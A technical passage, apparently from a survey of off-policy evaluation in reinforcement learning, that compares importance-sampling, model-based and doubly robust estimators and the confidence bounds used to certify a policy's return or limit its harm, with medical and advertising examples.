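where V is the true value function. Doubly robust estimation reaches this bound when its model is exact. However, the squared product of ratios is still there. If an analyst treated each history in the running example as a separate state, even a perfect model would leave a standard error of 0.16 with 1,000 trajectories. When routes do meet, Jiang and Li's bound has a ratio of state-action occupancies in place of W_t, and in the running example it drops to 0.004.

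Thomas and Brunskill (2016) proposed two variants that accept some bias to reduce total error. Weighted doubly robust estimation divides the importance weights by their sum. MAGIC uses the doubly robust correction for the early part of a trajectory and the model alone for the rest, then blends the estimates from several switching points.

### Replacing the product with a ratio of occupancies

The *state-action occupancy* d_t(s, a) is the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. *Marginalised* or *stationary importance sampling* averages

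Σ_t r_t × d_t^e(s_t, a_t) / d_t^b(s_t, a_t)

over the logged trajectories, with e and b marking the evaluation and behaviour policies. The ratio is the average of W_t over all the logged routes that lead to the same state and action. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove this identity and use it to treat the weighting methods as one family, whose members differ in how much of the history they average over.

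The added assumption is that the state is *Markov*, meaning that it contains everything about the past that affects the future. The estimate is unbiased if the ratios are exact. In the running example the decisions are independent, so the ratio at every step is 1.8 or 0.2, and the standard error with 1,000 trajectories is 0.006.

How much marginalising helps depends on how much history the state can leave out. In the earlier example, a treatment is harmless up to 17 times in 20 and disastrous beyond that, so a Markov state has to include a running count of treatments. All trajectories with the same count have the same weight, so the occupancy ratio at the last step equals the full trajectory weight, and marginalising doesn't help.

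In practice the analyst has to estimate the occupancies. One method, which Bossens and Thomas summarise, takes the distribution of first states from the logs, uses single-step ratios to estimate how often the evaluation policy would move from each state to each next one, and applies those transitions forward one step at a time. Another estimates a single long-run ratio for all steps, which requires a finite state space and a process whose pattern of state visits becomes stable. An evaluation that uses estimated ratios is usually biased.

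### When a shorter product gives a larger variance

Liu and colleagues constructed two-step problems in which using fewer ratios increases variance. In their example 1c, action 2 earns a reward of 1, action 1 earns nothing, and both lead to the same next state. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 0.5, so each of the four possible paths makes up a quarter of the logs. The evaluation policy picks action 2 with probability 0.4. The table shows what each estimator returns for each path, using total reward without rescaling.

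| Actions | Total reward | Ordinary | Per-decision | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2, then 2 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Variance | | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

All three columns average 0.8, the correct value. On the best path, ordinary importance sampling multiplies the full reward of 2 by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which brings the largest entry closer to the others. Stationary weighting multiplies each reward by only one factor of 0.8, so that entry stays further from the others. Averaging over histories never increases the variance of a single reward's term, but the variance of the sum also depends on how the terms vary together.

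The order is different again in the other two examples. In 1a, the variances are 0.12 for ordinary, 0.2448 for per-decision and 0.20 for stationary weighting. In 1b, they are 0.5424, 0.4528 and 0.52, respectively. These results hold even though Liu and colleagues supplied the exact occupancy ratios.

They prove that per-decision weighting cannot be worse than ordinary weighting if trajectories with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards. They expect this condition to hold when the evaluation policy is close to optimal. In example 1c, the evaluation policy is worse than the behaviour policy (0.8 against 1.0), and safety tests are meant to catch such policies.

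The reversal holds only over short horizons. If the same choice repeats for more than two steps, ordinary weighting has lower variance than stationary weighting up to ten decisions, but at 20 decisions its variance is 28.3, compared with 3.2 for stationary weighting.

Liu and colleagues derive the general pattern for processes that keep returning to the same regions and forget where they started. Let c be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the evaluation policy from the behaviour policy, this time over the states and actions in the logs. If the single-step ratios are bounded above and away from zero, the weight of a typical logged trajectory shrinks like e^(−cT). For a long enough horizon, the variance of ordinary importance sampling is at least

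(J²/4) × exp(k c² T) − J²,

where J is the evaluation policy's expected total reward and k is a positive constant that depends on the problem.

Per-decision weighting usually has the same exponential growth. It avoids this growth if the discount factor times the largest single-step ratio is at most 1, or if rewards shrink fast enough over time. If the largest ratio is 1.8, the discount factor can be at most about 0.56, so a reward four steps away would count for less than a tenth of an immediate one, which is rarely the case in medical problems.

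The variance of stationary weighting grows no faster than T² if the single-step ratios and the long-run state ratios are bounded and the distributions of visited states settle down smoothly. Total reward can grow in proportion to T, so if it is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the variance need not grow with T. The T² rate cannot be improved in general. In one example where the first action decides every later reward, the stationary estimate is either 0 or 2T with equal probability, so its variance is T² even when the ratios are exact.

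When the ratios are estimated, Liu and colleagues bound the mean squared error of a single trajectory's estimate by a multiple of T²(1 + ε), where ε is the mean squared error of the ratios. For a certificate, it helps to consider the bias separately, and it can be as large as √ε on the 0-to-1 scale. If ε = 0.01, the estimate could be off by 0.1 on average, and more trajectories would reduce this bias only by improving the ratios.

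### Evaluating the policy in a learned environment

*Model-based evaluation* drops the weights altogether. The analyst uses the logs to estimate how states change, what rewards follow and when a trajectory ends, then simulates the evaluation policy in the resulting model and averages the returns:

Ĵ_M = (R̃₁ + … + R̃_m) / m,

where R̃₁ to R̃_m are the returns of m simulated runs. The variance falls because every logged decision in a state contributes to the estimate for that state, whichever trajectory it came from. In the running example, 1,000 trajectories contain about 10,000 uses of each action, and the estimated success rates give a standard error of 0.004, as low as Jiang and Li's bound allows.

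That figure relies on knowing that the decisions are independent. In general, the estimate is biased if the model is inaccurate for the states and actions that the evaluation policy reaches.

*Fitted Q evaluation* learns the value function without simulating anything. It begins with an arbitrary function Q̂₀ and repeatedly fits a new one by regression, so that Q̂_k(s, a) predicts the immediate reward plus the average of Q̂_{k−1} over the evaluation policy's choices in the next state. After enough rounds, Q̂_k should approximate the true value function. However, Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result showing that the successive fits can diverge even with infinite data, perfect optimisation and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the true value function.

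The standard remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that computing one step of reward plus next-state value from any function in the chosen family gives a function that is also in the family. Enlarging the family can break this assumption, whereas in ordinary regression it can only improve the best available fit.

Given completeness, Jiang and Xie show that a related method has an error of at most the order of

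V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C_π × log(|F| / δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of logged decisions, γ is the discount factor, V_max is the largest possible total reward, |F| is the number of candidate functions, and C_π is the largest ratio between the evaluation policy's occupancy and the frequencies in the data. In their one-state example from the previous section, C_π is only 2 at any horizon length. They also show that the error in the policy's estimated value is proportional to the function's average one-step error over the states the *evaluation* policy visits. If the logs rarely include those states, a good fit to the logs is little evidence that those errors are small.

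### What the comparisons found

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) made the most extensive of the older comparisons in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions and ten random seeds per experiment. They found the true values by running each evaluation policy 10,000 times. They then counted how often each method's error came within 10% of the best method's under the same conditions.

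| Method | Conditions Voloshin and colleagues recommend it for | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q | Severely wrong model | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Random environment, severe policy mismatch | 23.7% |
| Long-run occupancy ratio | Long horizon, mild mismatch | 19.0% |
| Per-decision, weights divided by their sum | Short horizon, mild mismatch | 4.7% |

They found no clear winner, and even the best method in the table was near the top in fewer than a third of the conditions. Large mismatches hurt every method. They favoured direct methods such as fitted Q when data was scarce, but hybrids that combine a model with importance weights caught up as the data grew. When the experimenters hid part of the state, the hybrids did much better than the direct methods. When the behaviour policy's probabilities were poorly estimated, simple direct methods beat both the hybrids and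 pure weighting. A hospital with unrecorded probabilities and incomplete records has both problems, which call for different methods, and it cannot run the new policy 10,000 times to find out which problem matters more.

More recent evidence is similar. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares six estimators on one-step problems where a fixed rule selects k people for a treatment. In one comparison, the weighting methods had errors of 0.142 to 0.215, while the model-based and doubly robust methods had errors of 0.035 to 0.125. When the benchmark fitted models on separate parts of the data, the model-based family won in 89–100% of the 72 configurations whose true values were known exactly. Across all 225 configurations it won in only 62–68%, and the pure model was the worst of the six estimators on two data sets. A severely wrong model could also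 reverse the ranking of the pure model and the doubly robust estimate.

Agreement between estimators is sometimes no evidence that they are accurate. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt collection, estimates the behaviour probabilities by counting and uses a table of average rewards. In this set-up, the model-based, ordinary and weighted estimates are algebraically identical whenever the data cover the evaluation policy's actions. The doubly robust correction is then zero, so the doubly robust estimate is the same too, and the four estimates are not independent checks.

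Theory also suggests that no single estimator will be best in every setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the best achievable precision depends on the kind of process that produced the data. Assuming a Markov state can make an estimate more precise, but if the assumption is unjustified, the analyst is no longer estimating the original quantity.

### Why a smaller error may not help a certificate

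Benchmarks usually rank estimators by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. A certificate needs a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true value, and bias cannot be estimated from the spread of the data.

The treatment that becomes disastrous after 17 uses shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an analyst has 100,000 trajectories and builds a model whose state leaves out the running count of uses. Almost every logged patient did well, so the model estimates the evaluation policy's value at about 0.9997, with a standard error near 0.0001, when the true value is 0.32. Ordinary importance sampling works tolerably in this case, giving about 0.32 with a standard error of 0.02, because the trajectories with enormous weights all have a return of zero. The model's standard error is about 200 times smaller, but an analyst who relied on it would certify a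 policy that harms about two in three patients.

The same problem appears in simulations in less extreme forms. In *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with 20 trajectories of 20 steps and dimension 10, the method LFQ has a root-mean-square error of 0.17, against 0.46 for the method SAVE. But LFQ's error is almost entirely bias. Its estimates average 0.17 below the truth with a standard deviation of 0.01, and with 50 trajectories the bias is unchanged while the standard deviation rounds to zero. Underestimates are at least cautious, but at dimension 100, again with 20 trajectories, LFQ overestimates by 0.73 on average.

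*Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) measures how bias affects confidence intervals. Its simulations estimate the effect of a very small change in policy over two decisions, using samples of 1,000. The intervals from a direct, model-based estimator contained the true effect in 53% of simulations with five covariates and 37% with ten. A corrected estimator had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true effect in 94% and 95% of simulations, respectively.

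If an estimator's expected value exceeds J(π_e) by at most a known amount b, the analyst can subtract b from the certificate's lower bound and keep the guarantee. For a learned model or an estimated occupancy ratio, b depends on errors in states that may rarely appear in the logs, and the analyst cannot bound those errors from the logs alone. With known behaviour probabilities and full support, ordinary importance sampling, per-decision importance sampling, and doubly robust estimation with a model fitted on separate data are unbiased, but their variance remains a difficulty.

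## From an estimate to a confidence bound

An unbiased estimate is too high in some data sets and too low in others, so comparing it directly with a threshold would not limit false certificates. The lower confidence bound L is the estimate minus an allowance for chance. This allowance is hard to set with importance weights, because a few trajectories can account for most of the estimate's expected value, and those trajectories may be missing from the log.

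The weighted return of trajectory i is X_i = w_iR_i, and the average of all n weighted returns, X̄, is the ordinary importance sampling estimate. If the trajectories are independent and the four conditions from the opening section hold, the X_i are never negative and each has mean J(π_e). A *concentration inequality* bounds how far an average of independent variables is likely to be from its mean. Thomas and colleagues compared three existing inequalities and built a fourth for weighted returns.

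### Three standard inequalities

Let b be the largest possible weighted return. Returns are at most 1, so b is no larger than the largest possible weight. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_e) ≥ X̄ − b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The allowance depends only on b, δ and n, so it is the same whether the weighted returns vary a little or a lot. In the 20-decision example, b is about 127,500. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 493, for a return between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.4 trillion trajectories.

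Maurer and Pontil's *empirical Bernstein* inequality (2009) also uses the sample variance of the weighted returns, V:

J(π_e) ≥ X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here b is divided by n − 1 instead of √n, so in the same example about 11 million trajectories would bring the last term down to 0.1. That term also keeps the inequality valid when the sample variance V is misleading. If a log happens to contain no large weights, V is small, and the last term allows for the large weights that were not sampled.

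Anderson's inequality (1969) avoids b by using the whole sample. Sort the weighted returns so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_n, and set z₀ = 0. Then

J(π_e) ≥ z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) × min( 1, i/n + ε ), with ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. The largest number in the formula is z_n, the largest value observed. The reasoning is that, with high probability, the observed share of trajectories above any given level exceeds the true share by no more than ε.

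Apart from rounding, the bound is the sample average with the top fraction ε of the observations replaced by zeros. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the top 429 are replaced. This lowers the average only slightly if the weighted returns are evenly spread, but much more if a few hundred trajectories account for most of the estimate, as can happen with importance sampling. Anderson's inequality also requires the weighted returns to be identically distributed, so Thomas and colleagues could use it only when a single behaviour policy had produced all the data.

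### Capping the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues' own bound replaces each weighted return with

Y_i = min( X_i, c ),

for some cap c. Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on J(π_e). The largest possible value is now c instead of b, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives

J(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

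where Ȳ and V_Y are the average and sample variance of the capped values. (Capping lowers the mean, so it helps only with lower bounds, which becomes a problem when the quantity of interest is a harm.)

The full theorem allows a different cap for each trajectory, which is useful when the data come from several behaviour policies whose weights have different ranges. It requires only that the mean of each X_i be at most J(π_e). The bound therefore remains valid for returns even if the support condition fails, since missing actions can only lower the estimate.

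A large cap c brings back the penalty for a wide range, while a small one discards returns that the evaluation policy would earn. The theorem also requires c to be fixed independently of the data used in the bound. Trying many caps on the same trajectories and keeping the best result would favour caps that did well by chance.

Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the trajectories. They use the mean and variance of this small sample to predict the bound that the other 19/20 would give for each possible cap c, and pick the c with the highest prediction. They then compute the bound itself from the 19/20. They call this scheme ad hoc and chose the fraction 1/20 from preliminary experiments. The bound is still valid, because a badly chosen cap only makes it lower than it could have been.

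One can also fix a threshold and solve the formula for δ, which gives the confidence that the policy meets that threshold. Thomas and colleagues plot this confidence for every possible threshold, so a company can see the risk of a small loss as well as the chance of a large gain.

### The mountain-car test

Thomas and colleagues tested the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each trajectory had 20 decisions. The behaviour policy was mediocre, and they adjusted it in a direction that should improve performance to produce the evaluation policy. In 100,000 logged trajectories, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316.

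The last column of the table gives their 95% lower bounds. The other two columns are calculations for the running example, assuming the data divide about as expected. The true expected return in both is 0.68.

| Bound | One decision, 1,000 records | 20 decisions, 100,000 trajectories | Mountain car, 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.610 | −493 | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.594 | about −11 | −129,703 |
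| Anderson | 0.603 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Truncated | 0.591 | 0.20 | 0.154 |

A lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that cannot be negative is valid but useless. (Thomas and colleagues give the largest possible weighted return in the mountain-car test as about 10 to the power 9.4, or 2.5 billion. The Hoeffding and Bernstein figures both imply a value of about 1.5 billion, so they do not follow from the stated b.)

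Anderson's bound amounts to removing the top 429 trajectories, which lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055. Those trajectories are 0.43% of the data but supplied about 71% of the average. The truncated bound keeps part of their contribution. The best cap was around 100, and with 95,000 trajectories the term for the range then lowers the bound by only about 0.009.

With a single decision, the four bounds differ by less than 0.02, and Hoeffding's is the highest. The largest weight is only 1.8, so capping the weights isn't worthwhile, and the more elaborate bounds are slightly looser. The choice of inequality starts to matter when the ratios are multiplied over many decisions.

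The middle column also shows the limits of truncation, which removes the extreme penalties but doesn't add evidence about what the evaluation policy does most of the time. The best cap in that example is around 600, but 68% of the evaluation policy's trajectories have weights of about 1,570 or more. Capping alone lowers the mean from 0.68 to about 0.34, and the allowance for chance subtracts another 0.14. A policy with a true return of 0.68 would therefore fail any threshold above about 0.20, even with 100,000 trajectories.

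### The advertising test

In the second experiment, the policy chose which of two classes of advertisement to show a website visitor. Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to real data from a Fortune 50 company's website, with 31 numbers describing each user. Each trajectory lasted 20 decisions, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.38% of decisions led to a click, so most trajectories had a return of zero.

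The experimenters could run both policies in the simulator a million times. The behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the evaluation policy 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. (These figures are not rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

The truncated bound certified a value of at least 0.077 with 95% confidence from 2 million trajectories of the behaviour policy, just above the 0.0765 of current practice. The website received several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting 2 million trajectories would take less than two weeks if each visitor supplied one. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 with up to 20 million trajectories.

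A certified gain of 0.0005 clicks might not justify switching policies, so Thomas and colleagues collected another 3 million trajectories under the old policy. The bound rose to 0.0803, for a certified gain of about 5%. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The result appears in the paper as "0.81", which must be a misprint, probably for 0.081, since the true value is 0.086.

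This is a favourable case for off-policy certification because the log is very large and there are only two actions. It was also run in a simulator, so the new policy met exactly the same environment as the old one, whereas a real website's visitors and advertisements change.

### Approximate bounds and when a long tail breaks them

Most applied work has far fewer than 2 million trajectories, which makes approximate bounds attractive. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as if it followed a normal distribution and gives

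L = X̄ − t × √( V / n ),

where t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large sample. In the one-decision example it gives 0.637 from 1,000 records, higher than any of the exact bounds in the table.

The *bootstrap* estimates the spread of the average by resampling. The analyst draws with replacement from the original data to make, say, 2,000 new data sets of the same size, and computes the estimate in each. Roughly the 5th percentile of those estimates becomes the lower bound. A refined version called BCa adjusts the percentile for bias and skew.

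*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls an algorithm "safe" if its error rate stays below δ with no assumptions except about the environment, and "semi-safe" if it also needs an assumption that is false but reasonable, such as normality. In the paper's mountain-car experiments, the truncated bound needed 900 trajectories to approve an improved policy, while the BCa bootstrap could do so with as few as 50. With every method, fewer than 0.6% of the mountain-car approvals were wrong, well below the 5% allowed.

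They also tested the bounds on samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Over 100,000 trials at each sample size, the truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate rose towards 5% as the sample grew, while BCa's was near 5% at every sample size.

This test is less demanding than it looks. In 100,000 draws from that gamma distribution, the largest would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The same objection applies to the argument that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, because the measurements in an ordinary clinical study do not have tails this heavy.

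Whether a long tail is dangerous depends on its direction. When returns are between 0 and 1, a log with no large weights usually makes both the estimate and the t-test's bound too low, which leads to a needless refusal. When returns are negative, such a log makes the estimate too high, which can lead to certifying an unsafe policy.

If we subtract 1 from every return in the 20-decision example, returns run from −1 to 0 and the evaluation policy's true value is −0.32. The ranking of policies stays the same, but trajectories with large weights now lower the estimate, and most logs of 1,000 trajectories contain too few of them. As a result, the t-test's nominal 95% lower bound exceeds the true value in more than half of all data sets.

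Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) met this problem in *Bootstrapping with Models*. In their preliminary experiments, bootstrapped importance sampling gave overconfident bounds until they rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. An analyst who checks the conditions of the truncated bound will avoid this mistake, because its theorem requires nonnegative weighted returns.

Rescaling does not prevent the bootstrap bound from being too high when it is used with weighted importance sampling. In the earlier example of a treatment that becomes disastrous after 17 uses, most data sets of 1,000 trajectories contain only returns of 1. The estimate from every bootstrap resample is then exactly 1, so the bootstrap bound is also 1, although the policy's true value is 0.32. The truncated bound would exceed 0.32 in at most 5% of data sets.

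Using an approximate bound is reasonable when the weights are moderate. Thomas and colleagues point out that the exact bound also assumes a stationary environment, and if that assumption is badly wrong, a slightly wrong assumption of normality may matter little by comparison. With weights like those in the 20-decision example, however, the error from the normal approximation can be large enough to reverse the decision.

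### Bootstrapping a model

Hanna and colleagues also applied the bootstrap to the model-based and weighted doubly robust estimators. In the model-based version, the analyst fits a new model of the environment to each resampled data set and simulates the evaluation policy in that model.

They tested both methods on mountain car, with 400 data sets for each sample size, and on a task where an agent has to steer between cliffs, with 100 for each. Both methods generally gave tighter bounds with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling, and their error rates were close to or below 5%, except when the data were extremely sparse.

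In the cliff task, Hanna and colleagues also fitted a type of model that could not represent the true dynamics. As they added data, the model-based bound converged to a value that was too low. An error in the other direction would have produced false certificates. Resampling cannot detect this kind of bias, because every resampled model has the same error.

They derived a limit on the model's bias, which an analyst could in principle subtract from the bound. For trajectories of T decisions with rewards of at most r_max, it is

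2√2 × T × r_max × √( E_b[ w log( p_e / p̂_e ) ] ),

where p_e and p̂_e are the probabilities of a trajectory under the evaluation policy in the real environment and in the model. The expression contains the largest possible total reward and an expectation weighted by w. Hanna and colleagues found it too loose to subtract, because doing so would use up the gain in efficiency.

The weighted doubly robust version avoids a permanent bias from the model, but in small samples its estimate is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. Hanna and colleagues argue that this is harmless when testing only whether the evaluation policy beats the behaviour policy, since an estimate pulled towards the behaviour policy's value should not exceed it. The argument does not apply to a fixed threshold. If the behaviour policy scores 0.80, the evaluation policy scores 0.60 and the hospital requires 0.70, the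 bias could push the estimate above 0.70 and cause a false certificate.

They recommend exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data. They prefer bootstrapped importance sampling if the model is poor, and the doubly robust bootstrap if the model's quality is unknown. When the behaviour policy is unknown, the model-based bootstrap may be the only one of these methods available, but its bias is also hard to check then.

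In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) tested the bootstrap methods on policies still being learned from logged mountain-car data. Each round supplied 300 trajectories, 20 for learning and the rest for evaluation, and they had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. Two of the three learning methods produced policies better than the behaviour policy. The bootstrap bound from weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, while the model-based and doubly robust bounds did, in one case by the fourth round. Because those policies were better, the result shows that models can prevent needless refusals to certify, but it is weak evidence about false certificates.

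### Intervals without the behaviour policy's probabilities

*CoinDICE*, by Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), computes a confidence interval from individual logged transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) without knowing which policy chose the actions. It looks for the ratio of each state-action pair's occupancy under the evaluation policy to its frequency in the data. When the data are reweighted by the correct ratio, the evaluation policy is in each state as often as it starts or arrives there, allowing for the discount factor. Checking this in every state is usually impractical, so the method checks it through a chosen set of features. It then varies the importance given to each transition slightly away from equal, within a limit set by the confidence level, and the lowest and highest policy values that result form the interval.

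CoinDICE's intervals have their stated coverage in the limit of infinite data if the features are rich enough. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but they found it conservative and used the limiting version in their experiments. They ran 200 trials in each setting. One setting was a slippery gridworld where the behaviour policy's value was 0.24 and the target policy's was about 0.74. CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than Bernstein, t-test and bootstrap intervals based on importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the intended level.

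Dai and colleagues prove that inadequate features can only raise the estimated value, which is the dangerous direction for a safety certificate, but they assume this error is absent for most of the analysis. In their test with a simulated robot arm, they measured coverage against the median estimate of many neural networks trained on the logs. A certificate has to cover the policy's actual performance, and this check misses any error that the networks share.

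*Kernel Bellman intervals* start from the value function instead. The true value function Q satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that its value for a state and action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. For any candidate Q, let e_i be the amount by which logged transition i misses this equation. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, combine these errors as

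(1/n²) × Σ e_i × K(x_i, x_j) × e_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs of transitions and K measures how similar their states and actions are. Random errors tend to cancel between similar transitions, while systematic ones add up. A concentration inequality gives a level that this total will rarely exceed for the true Q. The lower bound is then the smallest policy value among all candidates that stay below the level, with a small correction for sampling the starting states.

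This method uses no importance weights and needs no behaviour probabilities. On two simulated control tasks, averaged over 50 trials, the intervals enclosed the true value and changed little as the behaviour policy became more random. Their validity depends on the candidates including the true value function. Feng and colleagues found that using fewer features made the intervals narrower, but warned that this also raises the risk of excluding the truth. Where the logs contain no data, only the choice of candidates limits what Q can be. A rich set of candidates gives a wide interval there, and restricting the set narrows the interval but may make it wrong.

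### Bounds that stay valid when the analyst keeps looking

In the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues computed a 95% bound, saw that the certified gain was small, collected more data and computed another. But an ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If an analyst computes three such bounds and acts on whichever looks good, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%, and it grows with each further bound.

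A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst can therefore check the bound after every record and stop whenever it clears the threshold. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructed such bounds for *contextual bandits*, problems in which each record is a single decision. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended them to logs where the behaviour policy changes as it learns.

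The construction works like a series of bets against a proposed value v. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, after t records, has

(1 + λ₁(w₁R₁ − v)) × … × (1 + λ_t(w_tR_t − v)),

where the stake λ_i may depend only on earlier records and must be below 1/v, so that the capital never becomes negative. If v is the true value, each bet is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The lower bound at any moment is the smallest v against which the capital is still below 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence.

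In the one-decision example, a constant stake of 0.094 gives a lower bound of about 0.617 after 1,000 records. This is higher than any of the exact bounds in the table, even though it also remains valid whenever the analyst chooses to look. The stake suits a sample of about that size and would do less well with a much smaller or larger one. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a rule for adjusting the stakes as data arrive.

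These bounds hold even if the largest possible weight is unknown or infinite. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, yet a bound that depends on the largest possible weight must allow for 1,000. Their bound depends on the observed variation instead, and it can narrow at a rate of √(log log t / t) if the weighted rewards have a finite variance.

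A doubly robust version uses predicted rewards to reduce the variance. The predictions have to be truncated, because otherwise one large weight could make the capital negative. Looser truncation gives tighter bounds in large samples but wider ones in small samples.

The paper covers only single decisions, but the basic betting argument requires only non-negative quantities with the right mean, so it also applies to the weighted returns of whole trajectories. Such a bound would remain valid when checked repeatedly as data arrive, but over long horizons it would still be low, for the same reason as the truncated bound.

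## Bounding harm instead of return

Capped weights and missing actions can only lower an importance sampling estimate, so the estimate is cautious when a hospital wants to guarantee a minimum return. But the hospital may care more about limiting harm, which requires an upper bound on harm. The same two effects then lower the estimate of harm and make a dangerous policy look safe.

Let H be 1 if a trajectory contains the harm in question and 0 if it does not. The evaluation policy's harm rate is h(π_e) = E_e[H], and a harm certificate needs an upper confidence bound U with

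Pr( U ≥ h(π_e) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The hospital accepts the policy if U is at or below its limit. A false certificate therefore requires U to be too low.

### When a low estimate is the dangerous one

Thomas and colleagues prove that missing support can only lower the expected estimate of return, assuming returns are never negative. Harm is never negative either, so by the same proof, missing support can only lower the expected estimate of harm.

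Suppose that 2% of the evaluation policy's actions never occur in the logs, and that the other 98% cause harm 0.1% of the time. With unlimited data, importance sampling gives

0.98 × 0.1% = 0.098%.

The true harm rate is 0.098% plus 2% of the harm rate of the unlogged actions, so it could be as high as 2.098%. If the hospital's limit is 0.5%, the policy exceeds it if the unlogged actions harm more than about one in five of the patients who receive them. Weighted importance sampling gives 0.1%, which is correct only if the unlogged actions are exactly as harmful as the logged ones.

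Capping also understates harm, even when support is complete. In the earlier example of a treatment that is harmless up to 17 uses in 20 and disastrous beyond that, the evaluation policy causes a disaster in 68% of its runs, all in trajectories with weights above 1,500. Capping the weighted harms at 600, about the best cap for the return in the 20-decision example, lowers their mean from 68% to 12%. With 100,000 trajectories, adding the usual allowances for chance gives a supposed upper bound of only about 25%.

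### Logs that contain no harm

If the logs contain no harm, every weighted harm w_iH_i is zero, and so are their average and sample variance. A t-test and the bootstrap then both give an upper bound of zero at any confidence level, even with only two trajectories.

In the example of the disastrous treatment, 82% of logs with 1,000 trajectories contain no disaster. For those logs, the t-test's upper bound on the evaluation policy's disaster rate is 0%, but the true rate is 68%.

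Published methods are open to this error. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a one-sided t-test on importance-weighted safety costs, where each cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. They allow a new policy to run if its upper bound is no higher than a threshold, which can be an estimate of the previous policy's cost. If a log contains no violations, the bound is zero and every candidate passes. They call the normality assumption reasonable for large samples, but the sample size needed depends on how rare violations are. Their pole-balancing test began with a random policy, which is the easier case because a poor policy produces plenty of violations. The risk of this error grows as the policy in use improves and its violations become rare.

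*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that has the same weakness if the user scores an undesirable outcome as −1 and any other outcome as 0, an example given in the paper. The algorithm rejects a candidate when a lower bound on its score is below an upper bound on the score of current practice. In a harm-free log both bounds are zero, so the algorithm rejects no candidate that has any relevant data. The paper's insulin experiment is less exposed because its measure of harm is graded and starts when blood glucose falls below 6 mmol/L, so even mildly low readings give the test some variation.

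### Two repairs

A footnote in the same paper contains the idea for a repair. It scores a harmless outcome as 1 and a harmful one as 0, and requires the expected score to be high enough. For an upper bound on harm, the analyst finds a lower bound L on the mean of w(1 − H) and reports

U = 1 − L.

Call this the *complement bound*. Its expected value before any allowance for chance is one minus the weighted rate of harmless outcomes. In the missing-support example that is

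1 − 0.98 × 0.999 = 2.098%,

the worst case exactly. The evaluation policy's unlogged behaviour adds nothing to the harmless total, so the bound counts all of it as harmful. Capping also becomes cautious again, since it lowers L and raises U.

A harm-free log no longer gives zero automatically, because each w(1 − H) equals the trajectory's weight. In the 82% of logs with no disaster, the weights average about 0.32 across logs, so the complement bound averages at least 68%, which is the true harm rate. Unlike the t-test on harm, the complement bound counts the missing weight as harm.

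The other repair needs full support and a known largest weight b. No harm can have a weight above b, so

h(π_e) = E_b[wH] ≤ b × E_b[H] = b × h(π_b).

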